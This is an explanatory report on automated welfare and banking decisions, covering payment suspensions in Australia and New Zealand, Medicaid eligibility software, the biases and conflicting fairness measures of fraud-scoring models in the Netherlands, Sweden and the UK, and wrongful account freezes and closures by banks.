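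DEWR paused more kinds of cancellation, along with the one-week and two-week penalties, in September 2024 and March 2025, but most suspensions continued. Deloitte counted about 195,000 people who had a payment suspended in the last quarter of 2024, around 30% of those with tasks to complete. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that automatic suspensions in the Penalty Zone made it harder for people to challenge penalties. He recommended that people ideally get five days to explain themselves or get back in touch before a suspension takes effect.

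On 26 October 2026 DEWR restarted two of the paused measures, as planned. It can again cancel payments to people who don't reconnect with their employment service within four weeks of being told to, and suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work. The cancellations that affected the 964 people remain paused, and DEWR expects to resume them in early 2027.

In September 2024 DEWR found that the system was also misapplying the rule on reconnecting by counting the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two days too few. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026), who heads DEWR, made the restart conditional on system tests and clearer guidance for officers. Duggan listed greater human involvement as a condition only for the penalties that are still paused.

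This distinction matters to the critics because the restarted rule could affect far more people than the 964. In a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre and four other groups (2026) say the restarted powers were used to cancel payments more than 80,000 times in a single year before the pause. That figure counts all cancellations, not only wrongful ones. The groups object that DEWR has not shown how its new process will prevent unlawful decisions, and that people routinely wait more than three hours to reach its helpline about a penalty.

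### Suspension by default in New Zealand

New Zealand's annual benefit checks went wrong in 2026 for two reasons. Under the Mandatory Reviews Act 2025, the Ministry of Social Development suspends people's assistance if they don't respond in time or don't provide the information it needs.

One problem was that the Act itself lacked a clause to protect the Winter Energy Payment of people on a state or veteran's pension if they replied late. MSD had never intended a late reply to affect this payment, and it accepted responsibility for the omission. According to MSD, the suspensions affected 16,270 pensioners, and the most it owed any of them was NZ$301.06.

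Comparing the software with the law would have revealed the mistake in Australia but not the problem in New Zealand, where the law itself left the payments open to suspension. To find the problem there, MSD would have had to compare the law with its purpose, for example by working through the case of a pensioner who replies late.

The other problem was the backlog of replies described earlier, which grew partly because fewer people than expected used MSD's online forms. People suspended because of the backlog received NZ$390 in arrears on average if they were on a main benefit, and NZ$140 if they were on supplementary payments. Some missed no payments, because MSD lifted the suspension before their next payment was due.

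MSD could not say at first how many people its backlog had affected. Staff went through 51,000 files one by one to find out. They cleared the backlog in mid-August.

An agency can prevent this kind of suspension by stopping the countdown when a reply arrives instead of when someone processes it. Some ineligible people would be paid for longer, but the agency would bear the cost of its own delay.

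### Medicaid rules in contractors' code

In the United States, private companies build much of the software that decides who gets Medicaid, the public health insurance that covers about 67 million people with low incomes or disabilities. At least 25 states have hired Deloitte, the firm that reviewed Australia's system, to build or run their Medicaid software. These contracts are worth at least $6 billion, according to Fortune (2024).

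People can qualify for Medicaid in several ways, each with its own rules. Some disabled workers, for example, can have half of their earnings ignored. Suppose the income limit is $2,000 a month and a disabled woman earns $3,000. She qualifies, because only $1,500 counts. But if the software doesn't register her disability, it applies the wrong formula to her correct income record, counts the full $3,000, and rejects her.

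Something similar seems to have happened to Marie Noon, a Michigan woman with a rare form of arthritis. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* (July 2026) reports that she applied in August 2025. The state replied that she earned too much and was not disabled. Her lawyer believes the state already had all the information it needed to show otherwise. Noon paid hundreds of dollars for medicines before the state approved her in January.

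The order in which software tests the routes can also matter. In 2024 a lobbyist for mental health services told Michigan officials that the system was automatically enrolling disabled people in Plan First, which covers little more than birth control and treatment for sexually transmitted infections. Since January 2025 the system has had to rule out every other kind of coverage before it approves Plan First. The state says it did not make this change to correct an error. In Texas, the state confirmed that it had wrongly put a young woman with Down syndrome into a similar limited programme. Her lawyer says her full coverage lapsed, which the state denies.

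These cases do not show how common such mistakes are. Noon's lawyer hears of perhaps two or three similar denials a month. Deloitte found no fault causing "routine denials" for disabled people, and Michigan is not aware of any widespread problem. Enrolment in the state's category for disabled people fell by 10% over about four years, but the state gives other reasons, including renewals after the pandemic.

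The evidence from Tennessee is stronger. In 2020, people on Medicaid sued the state, but not Deloitte, which had built its eligibility software. They argued that the software did not reliably check whether applicants qualified under several disability categories. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Tennessee had violated federal law and the US Constitution.

When a contractor writes the code, it can be hard to tell who made a mistake. State officials and Deloitte decide together, in private, how to turn policy into code, according to an earlier KFF Health News investigation. Deloitte says the states own the systems and direct how they operate. Another KFF Health News investigation found that corrections often add greatly to the cost of the original contract, which can delay the corrections.

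Michigan's auditor warned in 2010 that Deloitte had not passed on the knowledge the state needed to run its system independently. The state now considers itself fully able to do so, but it has a $197.4 million contract with Deloitte that lasts until 2030.

States must now add many new rules to these systems. President Trump's 2025 tax and spending law restricts Medicaid and SNAP, the federal food aid programme. The SNAP restrictions began to take effect in 2025, and most of the major Medicaid changes start in late 2026. By 2034, about 7.5 million people are projected to lose Medicaid and 2.4 million to lose SNAP.

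Those projections will make mistakes harder to spot, because officials already expect enrolment to fall. Many of the new restrictions don't apply to children, older people or disabled people, so the software must record both that someone qualifies and why. If it doesn't record that someone like Noon is disabled, it could apply restrictions that the law exempts her from.

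## Do fraud scores learned from data pick out the right people?

The programs in the previous section applied written rules, which an auditor could compare with the law. A fraud score learned from past cases has no written rules, so the main way to check it is to see whom it flags and how often the flags are right. Checks guided by scores in Rotterdam and at the UK's benefits department found fraud more often than random checks did. But these scores, and similar ones in Sweden and Amsterdam, flagged some groups more often than others. In Sweden and the UK, the flags on some of those groups were wrong more often.

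### How a city turns past cases into a score

Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021, using a model that it built with the consulting firm Accenture. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* describes how the model worked. It was written by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, who worked with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city gave them the model and its code, and accidentally included some of the training data in another file.

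The city took people it had already investigated and labelled each one "yes fraud" or "no fraud". It added 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on the person's appearance. A program used this data to build 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions that ends in a number. Each new tree corrected errors left by the trees before it, and the program combined their numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

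The score ranks people, but someone has to decide how high a score leads to an investigation. In practice this depends on how many cases staff can handle. Rotterdam investigated about 1,000 of its highest-scoring recipients in an average year. With twice the staff, it could have investigated another 1,000 people with lower scores, even though their behaviour had not changed.

Some of those people only had to show documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and sometimes cancellation.

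### Why the labels repeat old suspicions

A model can only learn from the cases that someone chose to investigate. Suppose a city investigates 100 women because of anonymous tips and 100 men because they live in a particular neighbourhood. The tips are good, so 40 of the women turn out to have broken a rule, compared with 20 of the men. A model trained on these 200 cases will tend to give women higher scores, although the difference came from the tips. If the city then investigates mostly women, its next training data will contain few men whose cases could correct the error.

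Rotterdam's training data had this weakness because it combined random checks with tips and with investigations of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Braun and colleagues could not establish which groups this put at a disadvantage. But about half of the people in the training data had a fraud label, while random checks found some breach of the rules in only about 21% of recipients.

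The data also included just 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Even so, age influenced the score more than any other input, and younger people got higher scores.

Checking a random sample avoids bias in who gets investigated, but the investigators' judgement may still be biased. For example, they may record an honest mistake as fraud more readily for some people than for others.

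### Two measures of fairness that can conflict

One test of a score's fairness is whether entitled people in different groups have the same chance of being flagged. Another is whether flags are equally likely to be correct for each group. A score usually cannot pass both tests if the groups have different rates of fraud.

In this invented example, two groups have 1,000 claimants each, of whom 200 are ineligible in group A and 100 in group B. The score flags half of the ineligible people in each group.

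| | Group A | Group B, with equal wrongful flagging | Group B, with equal accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ineligible people correctly flagged | 100 of 200 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Entitled people wrongly flagged | 80 of 800 | 90 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Entitled person's chance of a flag | 10% | 10% | 4.4% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 56% | 36% | 56% |

If entitled people in both groups have a 10% chance of being flagged, most flags in group B are wrong. If instead flags are right equally often in both groups, an entitled person in group A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in group B.

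The general relationship is *f* = *c* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *f* is an entitled person's chance of a flag, *c* is the share of ineligible people the score catches, *b* is the base rate and *p* is the share of flags that are correct. If *c* and *p* are the same for two groups, *f* must be higher in the group with the higher base rate. An agency could equalise *f* and *p* by catching 2.25 times as large a share of ineligible people in group B as in group A, but that would let far more of group A's ineligible people escape.

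The same conflict appeared in a model that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications, according to Lighthouse Reports. Among applicants who did not warrant an investigation, the model wrongly flagged 44% of those without Dutch nationality and 26% of the Dutch. But its flags on Dutch people were wrong 40% of the time, compared with 33% for everyone else. These figures support both the claim that the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants and the claim that its flags on them were more reliable. They also imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data, and 47% of the Dutch, warranted an investigation.

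Choosing between the measures means deciding whose interests matter more. The chance of a wrongful flag matters most to people entitled to their benefits, because it is their risk of an undeserved investigation. Agencies often prefer to measure how accurate the flags are, because inaccurate ones waste investigators' time.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It used a risk model to choose some of them, but the model did not decide how much they had to repay.

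The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model to score applications, and officials checked the ones with the highest scores. The model took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch national, so two families with the same income and childcare bills could get different scores if only one applicant was Dutch. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

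Officials also chose families without using the model. In 2014, for instance, they stopped the allowances of hundreds of parents because they suspected a childminding agency those parents used.

The heaviest losses came from an all-or-nothing repayment rule. If a parent received €10,000 towards childcare and had to pay another €1,000 herself, but could prove that she had paid only €800, the tax authority would demand the whole €10,000 back. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that repayments could be proportionate. Officials also classed many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which denied them a normal repayment plan.

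In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the parents. Later that month the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and more to those who could show larger losses. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. About 68,000 parents applied before the deadline at the end of 2023. By 2025 the state had recognised roughly 40,000 of them, and many with larger losses were still waiting for a final settlement.

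Braun and colleagues say it remains unclear how much of the harm began with the model. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which parents officials checked, but those parents would still have faced the repayment rule. Under a proportionate rule, the parent in the example would have owed a small part of her allowance instead of all of it, though the discrimination would have remained.

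### Changing one fact at a time in Rotterdam

Braun and colleagues tested how sex affected the scores from Rotterdam's model. They made two copies of its training data, listing everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. Because nothing else differed between the copies, any difference in the scores came from sex alone. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be put in the high-risk group.

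Language had a larger effect. When the journalists changed the data so that everyone spoke poor Dutch, people were about 2.2 times as likely to be rated high-risk as when everyone spoke it well. The city later acknowledged that its language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

The test gave a different result for parents. They appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as expected from their numbers. But when the journalists set everyone's number of children to one and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other facts that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

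The journalists' tests show what raised a person's score, but not whether raising it was a mistake, because the city refused to release the outcomes of its investigations. Without those outcomes, the journalists could not check whether women or people with poor Dutch actually broke the rules more often.

The model was not very accurate. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% better than picking people at random. If random checks find breaches in 21 of every 100 people, checks on people the model flagged would find them in about 32 of every 100, so about two-thirds of those flagged would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance data, called the model "essentially random guessing".

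Rotterdam changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021, and says it could not eliminate the bias. Outside auditors had also found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

### Extra flags that were wrong more often

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to score claims for a benefit that pays parents who miss work to care for a sick child, and to select some for investigation. The agency refused to release data on the model, but its supervisory body gave Lighthouse Reports the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of these, and the agency chose the other 1,047 at random. The random cases make it possible to estimate how many people in each group had made no mistake.

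| Group compared | Selected by the model | Wrongly flagged, among people with no mistake | Flags that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women, compared with men | Over 1.5 times as often | Over 1.7 times as often | 0.93 times as often |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish | Nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No university degree, compared with a degree | 3.3 times | Over 3 times | 1.19 times |
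| Income below the median, compared with above | 3.0 times | Over 3 times | 1.09 times |

The two fairness measures conflict for people with a foreign background, who were more likely to face an undeserved investigation even though the flags on them were more accurate. Both measures were worse for women than for men. In the random checks, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often and was wrong about them slightly more often. The agency therefore cannot defend the extra flags by saying that women make more mistakes.

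The model selected only about 0.5% of the year's 978,000 applicants, so the risk to any one woman was small, but an investigation could be serious. The agency's "control" department, which takes cases where staff suspect someone acted intentionally, checked the applicants with the highest scores. The standard checks, by contrast, allow that someone may have made a mistake, according to Amnesty International.

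The agency replied that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It had nevertheless designed its own equal-treatment test for its models. Lighthouse Reports calculated that the first step of that test would have passed a model that selected nearly four times as many women as men.

The agency stopped using the score in 2025 while Sweden's data protection authority was inspecting it, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. The agency said it wanted to assess whether the score complied with the EU's new AI law. It has no plans to bring the score back, partly because employers now send it data on absences from work. These records can show whether a particular parent missed work, whereas the score could only estimate the risk from other people's cases.

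In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score the fraud risk of requests for advances, which are loans to support people until their first Universal Credit payment. The DWP trained the model on the outcomes of earlier requests. When the model rates a request as high-risk, an employee decides whether to pay. The employee does not see the score and also gets some low-risk requests, so they cannot tell from the referral alone how the model rated the request.

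DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model referred different groups between April 2024 and March 2025, and how often those referrals were correct, meaning that an employee rejected the request. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Applicants | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
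| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

For people aged 55 to 65, as for Swedish women, the model made more referrals and a smaller share of them were correct. For non-UK nationals, the small difference in accuracy could be due to chance, so the model roughly passes the accuracy test. But it referred them more than twice as often, so the share of these applicants it wrongly referred was also more than twice as high.

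The DWP argues that fraudsters invent their circumstances, so their requests can resemble honest ones from a particular group. That might explain the extra referrals, but the honest applicants among them were still referred by mistake. The harm was smaller than in Rotterdam, since applicants whom staff approved typically waited one extra day for their money. The DWP found "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running, but decided to retrain it.

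The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, says nationality is not an input. IMA (2026) based this on confidential data the DWP let it see. A model can still refer foreigners more often if it uses other facts correlated with being foreign.

The DWP tested only one legally protected characteristic, age. It had too little data on the others because fewer than 70% of people with high-risk scores had answered its optional equality questions. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, had also found disparities by disability and marital status.

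The model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as random checks, but it has not saved much money. Over three years it directly saved less than £5 million by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The DWP pays about 1.4 million advances a year. The department credits its other controls with preventing much more fraud.

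The DWP scores every housing benefit recipient and sends councils a list of people to review, according to Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*. Two-thirds of the claims it flagged as high-risk were legitimate, as the first section described. That figure covers all flagged claims, so it doesn't show whether the score was worse for some groups.

The DWP may soon use scores more widely. In October 2026 an MP asked for the results of its machine-learning referrals, broken down by protected characteristic. The department gave no figures and replied that no such model refers claims directly for fraud investigation, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). A month later it was testing a model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).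 This is consistent with its earlier answer, because the department describes these reviews as checks on a claim's accuracy. Staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, so a biased score could affect many people.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias. Its model used 15 inputs and excluded nationality, sex and ethnic background. The city chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it calculated scores.

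The city also decided, before using the model on real applicants, that a fair model should wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group. It preferred this to equal accuracy because it wanted to spread the burden of undeserved investigations evenly.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the people it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely than Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. These disparities appeared even though nationality was not an input to the model.

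The city then reweighted its training data. Among past applicants who had warranted an investigation, it gave Western cases more weight and non-Western cases less, and it did the reverse among those who had not. This weakened the link between foreign nationality and suspicion in the data. When the city tested the new model, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants had almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown.

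Before the pilot, the City of Amsterdam announced that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it assessed applications better than staff did. The pilot ran for about three months in mid-2023, and the model screened every new welfare application. In the pilot, it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Investigations increased instead of decreasing, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. The city dropped the model that November.

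Lighthouse Reports concluded that the city had set the threshold too low, which probably explains the increase in investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted an investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not necessarily have removed the new bias against Dutch applicants, which is harder to explain.

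### Random checks and caseworkers also make mistakes

An agency without a score could choose whom to investigate at random. This gives everyone the same chance, but it subjects more innocent people to investigation. On the Rotterdam figures, finding 100 people who had broken a rule would take about 476 random checks, 376 of them on people who had done nothing wrong. If the score was 50% better than random selection, it would take about 317 checks, 217 of them pointless. Even this weak score would have spared about 160 people a pointless investigation for every 100 breaches found, but it would also have directed more of the remaining investigations at women, parents and people with poor Dutch.

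There is less evidence on how scores compare with caseworkers. Amsterdam's caseworkers also wrongly investigated women more often than men, but they seemed less likely to wrongly investigate foreign applicants than Dutch ones. The city's first model was more biased against vulnerable groups overall than its caseworkers. The reweighted model looked fairer than the caseworkers in testing, but the pilot could not confirm this because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers. The city could have tested which was fairer by randomly assigning new applications to the model or a caseworker, then sending a sample from each group to investigators who did not know which had flagged them.

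## Why do banks freeze and close the accounts of innocent customers?

Banks look for criminals among their customers much as benefits agencies look for fraud among claimants. A bank can face a large fine if it misses a money launderer, but it usually loses only the customer's business if it turns away someone innocent.

Banks also freeze an account when police trace stolen money to it. In Thailand and India, shopkeepers and employees have lost access to their accounts because they received a payment that investigators linked to a scam.

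### From a payment to a closed account

Suppose a man opens an account for his takeaway restaurant. The bank gives him a risk rating based on facts such as his industry and who owns the business. A restaurant that handles a lot of cash will probably get a higher rating than someone who only receives a salary.

Software then monitors his transactions. Some of it applies fixed rules, such as "flag any account where more than £5,000 arrives and leaves within a day", and some uses models trained on past cases. When the man sells his van for £9,000 and sends the money to his brother abroad the next morning, the software raises an alert.

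According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on anti-money-laundering work, an analyst must quickly decide whether an alert has an innocent explanation, calls for continued monitoring or needs deeper investigation. The analyst looks at the customer's payments and at a profile that includes earlier alerts. If alerts that analysts cleared still count against the customer, each false alert from the software makes analysts less likely to clear the next one.

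If the analyst opens a case, staff go through the man's records and may ask him for an explanation. If they remain suspicious, the law requires them to tell the authorities. In the US, this generally applies to suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The reports give investigators information that they may never act on. They are not findings of guilt, as the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, points out.

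The bank may then block payments while it investigates, or close the account afterwards. In the US, a report does not by itself require the bank to do either. Because the bank has to keep the report secret, the man may never find out that the sale of his van caused the problem, so he may not know to send the bank his receipt for the van.

### How many alerts are false?

People in the industry often say that more than 95% of money-laundering alerts are false, a figure that *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) attributes to industry estimates. Several sources give actual counts, but they measure success differently.

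The largest count comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of US banks. The second is GAO's example of a single community bank, as quoted on the website of Napier AI, which sells monitoring software. The third comes from *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), which compared an institution's existing rules for finding mule accounts with a new machine-learning model. A mule account is a bank account used to pass on stolen money, with or without its owner's knowledge.

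| Alerts | Number | What counted as success | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US banks in the survey, 2017 | About 16 million | A report to the authorities | 4% |
| One US community bank, 2018 | About 7,000 | A report to the authorities | 0.1% |
| Mule accounts, existing rules | 211 a month | An alert worth pursuing | 61% |
| Mule accounts, learned model | 302 a month | An alert worth pursuing | 89% |

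The 4% in the top row is reports divided by alerts. One report can draw on several alerts, so the share of alerts that contributed to a report may be higher. But a report records only a suspicion. At the median bank that kept track, 4% of reports led to further inquiries from law enforcement, although investigators can use a report without contacting the bank again.

The mule-account figures show that a high rate of false alerts isn't inevitable, but those rules targeted one kind of crime, while general monitoring has to cover everything from drug money to terrorism. The trial of the machine-learning model lasted only a month, and three analysts judged the alerts.

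As with benefit checks, the share of alerts that are false also depends heavily on how many accounts are actually suspicious. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* tested a model that caught 60% of suspicious accounts and wrongly flagged 15% of innocent ones. In the artificial test data, 20% of accounts were suspicious, and half of the model's alerts were right. If only 1% of accounts had been suspicious, about 96% of its alerts would have been false.

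A bank can reduce false alerts by flagging fewer people, but it will usually miss more criminals. A machine-learning model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB cut manual reviews by 51% but missed 20% of the suspicious cases, according to a review of earlier research, *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025).

None of these figures gives the share of frozen or closed accounts that belonged to innocent people. Analysts clear most alerts without the customer noticing, so criminals should make up a larger share of restricted accounts than of alerts. How much larger depends on how careful the bank is after an alert, and it has little financial reason to be careful with small customers.

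### Why closing an account can be the cheaper mistake

A hypothetical bank earns $100 a year from a small customer. If she were a money launderer, the bank would face $1 million in fines and legal costs. After an alert, it estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that she is one. Keeping her account open for another year would bring in $100 but carry an expected loss of $1,000, so the bank saves money by closing it. For the same reason, it would save money by closing the accounts of all 1,000 customers like her, even though 999 of them are innocent.

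In general, a bank gains financially by closing an account when *pL* > *v*, where *p* is the chance that the customer is a criminal, *L* is what the bank would lose if it missed a criminal, and *v* is what the customer is worth to the bank. In this example, the bank gains by closing the account if *p* is above 1 in 10,000. The calculation does not include the customer's own losses, such as a missed rent payment or a failed business.

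The bank could investigate until it was sure of her, but that is expensive. The Bank Policy Institute told the US Treasury's financial crime unit in 2024 that completing one suspicious activity report takes 21.41 hours on average, ten times the unit's own estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. At $50 an hour, 21 hours of work would cost $1,050, which is more than the bank would earn in ten years from the customer in the example. The institute is a trade group and was arguing for lighter requirements, so its estimate may be high.

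Banks often break the rules, but very large penalties are rare. According to RegReport's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020), US regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year from 2015 to 2018, but only a small percentage of those violations involved weaknesses that could lead to formal enforcement. A bank's managers may still worry more about one ruinous fine than about many small losses.

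There is some evidence that banks act on this worry. Greg Baer, speaking for a bank lobby group, told the US Senate that banks were leaving regions and businesses that regulators considered high-risk. He blamed the cost of compliance and "the draconian consequences of missteps" (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). Baer wanted the rules changed, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which had no such interest, found something similar. It estimated that 80% of banks in communities along the US border with Mexico had closed accounts over money-laundering concerns, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Urges Regulators to Review Effects of BSA/AML Regulations* (2018).

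That figure counts banks, not customers, and some of the closed accounts probably belonged to money launderers. GAO confirmed that the border region was at high risk, and branches there filed more than twice as many suspicious activity reports as branches in other high-risk areas. But customers there were also more likely to run cash-based businesses, which can look suspicious even when they are honest.

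### Two closed accounts in Europe

A joint investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) followed two people whose banks had cut them off. Koffi Agodjro, an imam, was working as a chaplain at the 2024 Paris Olympics when he found out the bank had closed his mosque's account without giving a reason. Atilio Andrade ran a small business in Valencia that sent customers' money abroad. His bank blocked his accounts without explanation, and when he moved to another bank, that bank froze his accounts almost immediately.

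After months of asking, Andrade learned that the second bank had recorded his money transfers as currency exchange. An expert told the journalists that banks consider currency exchange high-risk, so the wrong label might have repeatedly triggered the monitoring software. If so, the software could have been working as designed on a false description of his business, and correcting the label would have helped him more than improving the model.

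The first bank denied using AI to close accounts. The journalists obtained documents showing that the bank used automated systems to detect possible money laundering. The bank replied that it did use algorithms, but a person always made the final decision. AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?* says it is impossible to confirm reliably whether an algorithm caused either man's account to be closed. It also calls such errors very common, but two cases are not enough to show that.

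The investigation is more useful as evidence about motives. Mariola Marzouk, an industry insider, told the journalists that bank investigators "choose to err on the safe side" because they do not want to be held responsible if money laundering is later discovered. Individual analysts can reason the same way, because their employer is more likely to notice a missed criminal than a wrongly closed account.

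Jacques Sudre, the chief compliance officer of La Banque Postale, defended the banks. He said that 17,000 to 20,000 people in Paris alone assess these alerts, and argued that these reviewers protect customers and reduce errors. The next section covers how well such reviews work.

### Bank of America's three indicators

A bank can also freeze innocent customers' money because checking each case would take too much work. During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 US states, including California, onto prepaid debit cards. If a thief took money from a card, the cardholder could claim it back. Federal law required the bank to investigate each claim, and the bank had promised Californian cardholders that they would not be liable for losses they reported within a reasonable time.

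Until late September 2020, Bank of America's staff could compare where a withdrawal was made with the cardholder's address, check cash machine footage or contact the cardholder. The number of claims surged that summer. Many eligible people had been victims of identity theft, but a significant number of criminals were also collecting benefits and then filing false claims to get more, according to *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator.

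On 28 September the bank switched to an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim for stolen money met any one of them, the bank rejected it without further investigation and froze the account. The cardholder could no longer reach the benefits still in the account, and the bank refused new payments into it.

The filter used fixed rules rather than a score learned from data. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) found that the bank knew, or should have known, that the rules would catch honest people. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraudsters would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which it called "unmanageable" at that volume.

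More than 100,000 benefit cardholders met at least one indicator. The bank used the filter alone to reject about 188,000 claims before it stopped in June 2021. It did not freeze accounts for that whole period:

| Period | What happened to a flagged account |
| --- | --- |
| 28 September to 3 October 2020 | Frozen |
| 4 October to 2 December 2020 | Left open by mistake, then frozen around 17 December unless the customer had a challenge pending or had already won |
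| 3 December 2020 to 17 March 2021 | Frozen |
| 18 March to 8 June 2021 | Blocked, until the customer proved their identity to the bank |

A block also stopped every transaction, but customers could get it lifted by dealing directly with the bank. Before March 2021, the bank generally sent Californians with frozen accounts to the state's Employment Development Department to prove their identity again. The department had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week in July 2020, and in August it answered and resolved only 1% of calls. The bank had met with the department dozens of times that summer, but did not tell the department about the filter before switching it on.

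The letters rejecting people's claims did not mention the freeze. Some customers learned of it from another letter several days later, and others never received one. When they phoned, some of the bank's agents wrongly told them that the state had frozen the account. People went weeks or months without their benefits, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of their car.

The bank also ran the filter on more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already paid after its own investigators approved them, and it took the money back. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only if the customer asked.

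In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The CFPB also ordered it to compensate customers, at an estimated cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It may no longer reject a benefit cardholder's claim or freeze the account solely because of an automated filter. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

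The bank faced no penalties until almost two years after it turned the filter on. Before that, it avoided paying a refund each time it rejected a claim, and it did not have to check people's identities when it sent them to the state.

### Thailand follows stolen money to the shops

Thai authorities were trying to return money to scam victims. Scammers move stolen money quickly through a chain of mule accounts, and victims take about 20 hours on average to notice and report the theft. "So we have to cast a wide net," said Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of the Bank of Thailand, in Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025).

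In September 2025 the government's anti-scam centre and the banks traced the money beyond the mule accounts and froze accounts that had received transfers from them. According to a police commander in The Phuket News' *More bank accounts may be frozen* (2025), scammers had begun to buy goods from unsuspecting vendors and resell them for cash. A shopkeeper who sold a scammer a refrigerator could therefore have their account frozen because the payment came from a mule account.

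In the bank's records, the shopkeeper who sold a refrigerator looks much like an accomplice, because both received money from a mule account and the records don't show what it was for. South Africa's grants agency made a similar mistake when it counted every deposit as income. In Thailand, even a receipt might not prove that a seller is innocent, because the commander said that some vendors had staged fake sales with the scammers for a commission.

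Even a small transfer could lead to a freeze. According to a Facebook page quoted in Thai Newsroom's *Merchants seen insisting of cash payment as account freezing spreads* (2025), one person's account was frozen twice over a transfer of 860 baht, about $27. Some customers saw negative balances because police had told the bank to freeze more money than the account held. Others saw wrong balances because of an unrelated technical error at some banks on 1 September.

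People queued at cash machines that weekend, and market vendors put up signs refusing bank transfers. The central bank later confirmed that fear of freezes had caused abnormal cash withdrawals in September, and said payments had returned to normal by October, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026). The freezes therefore briefly affected people whose own accounts were never frozen.

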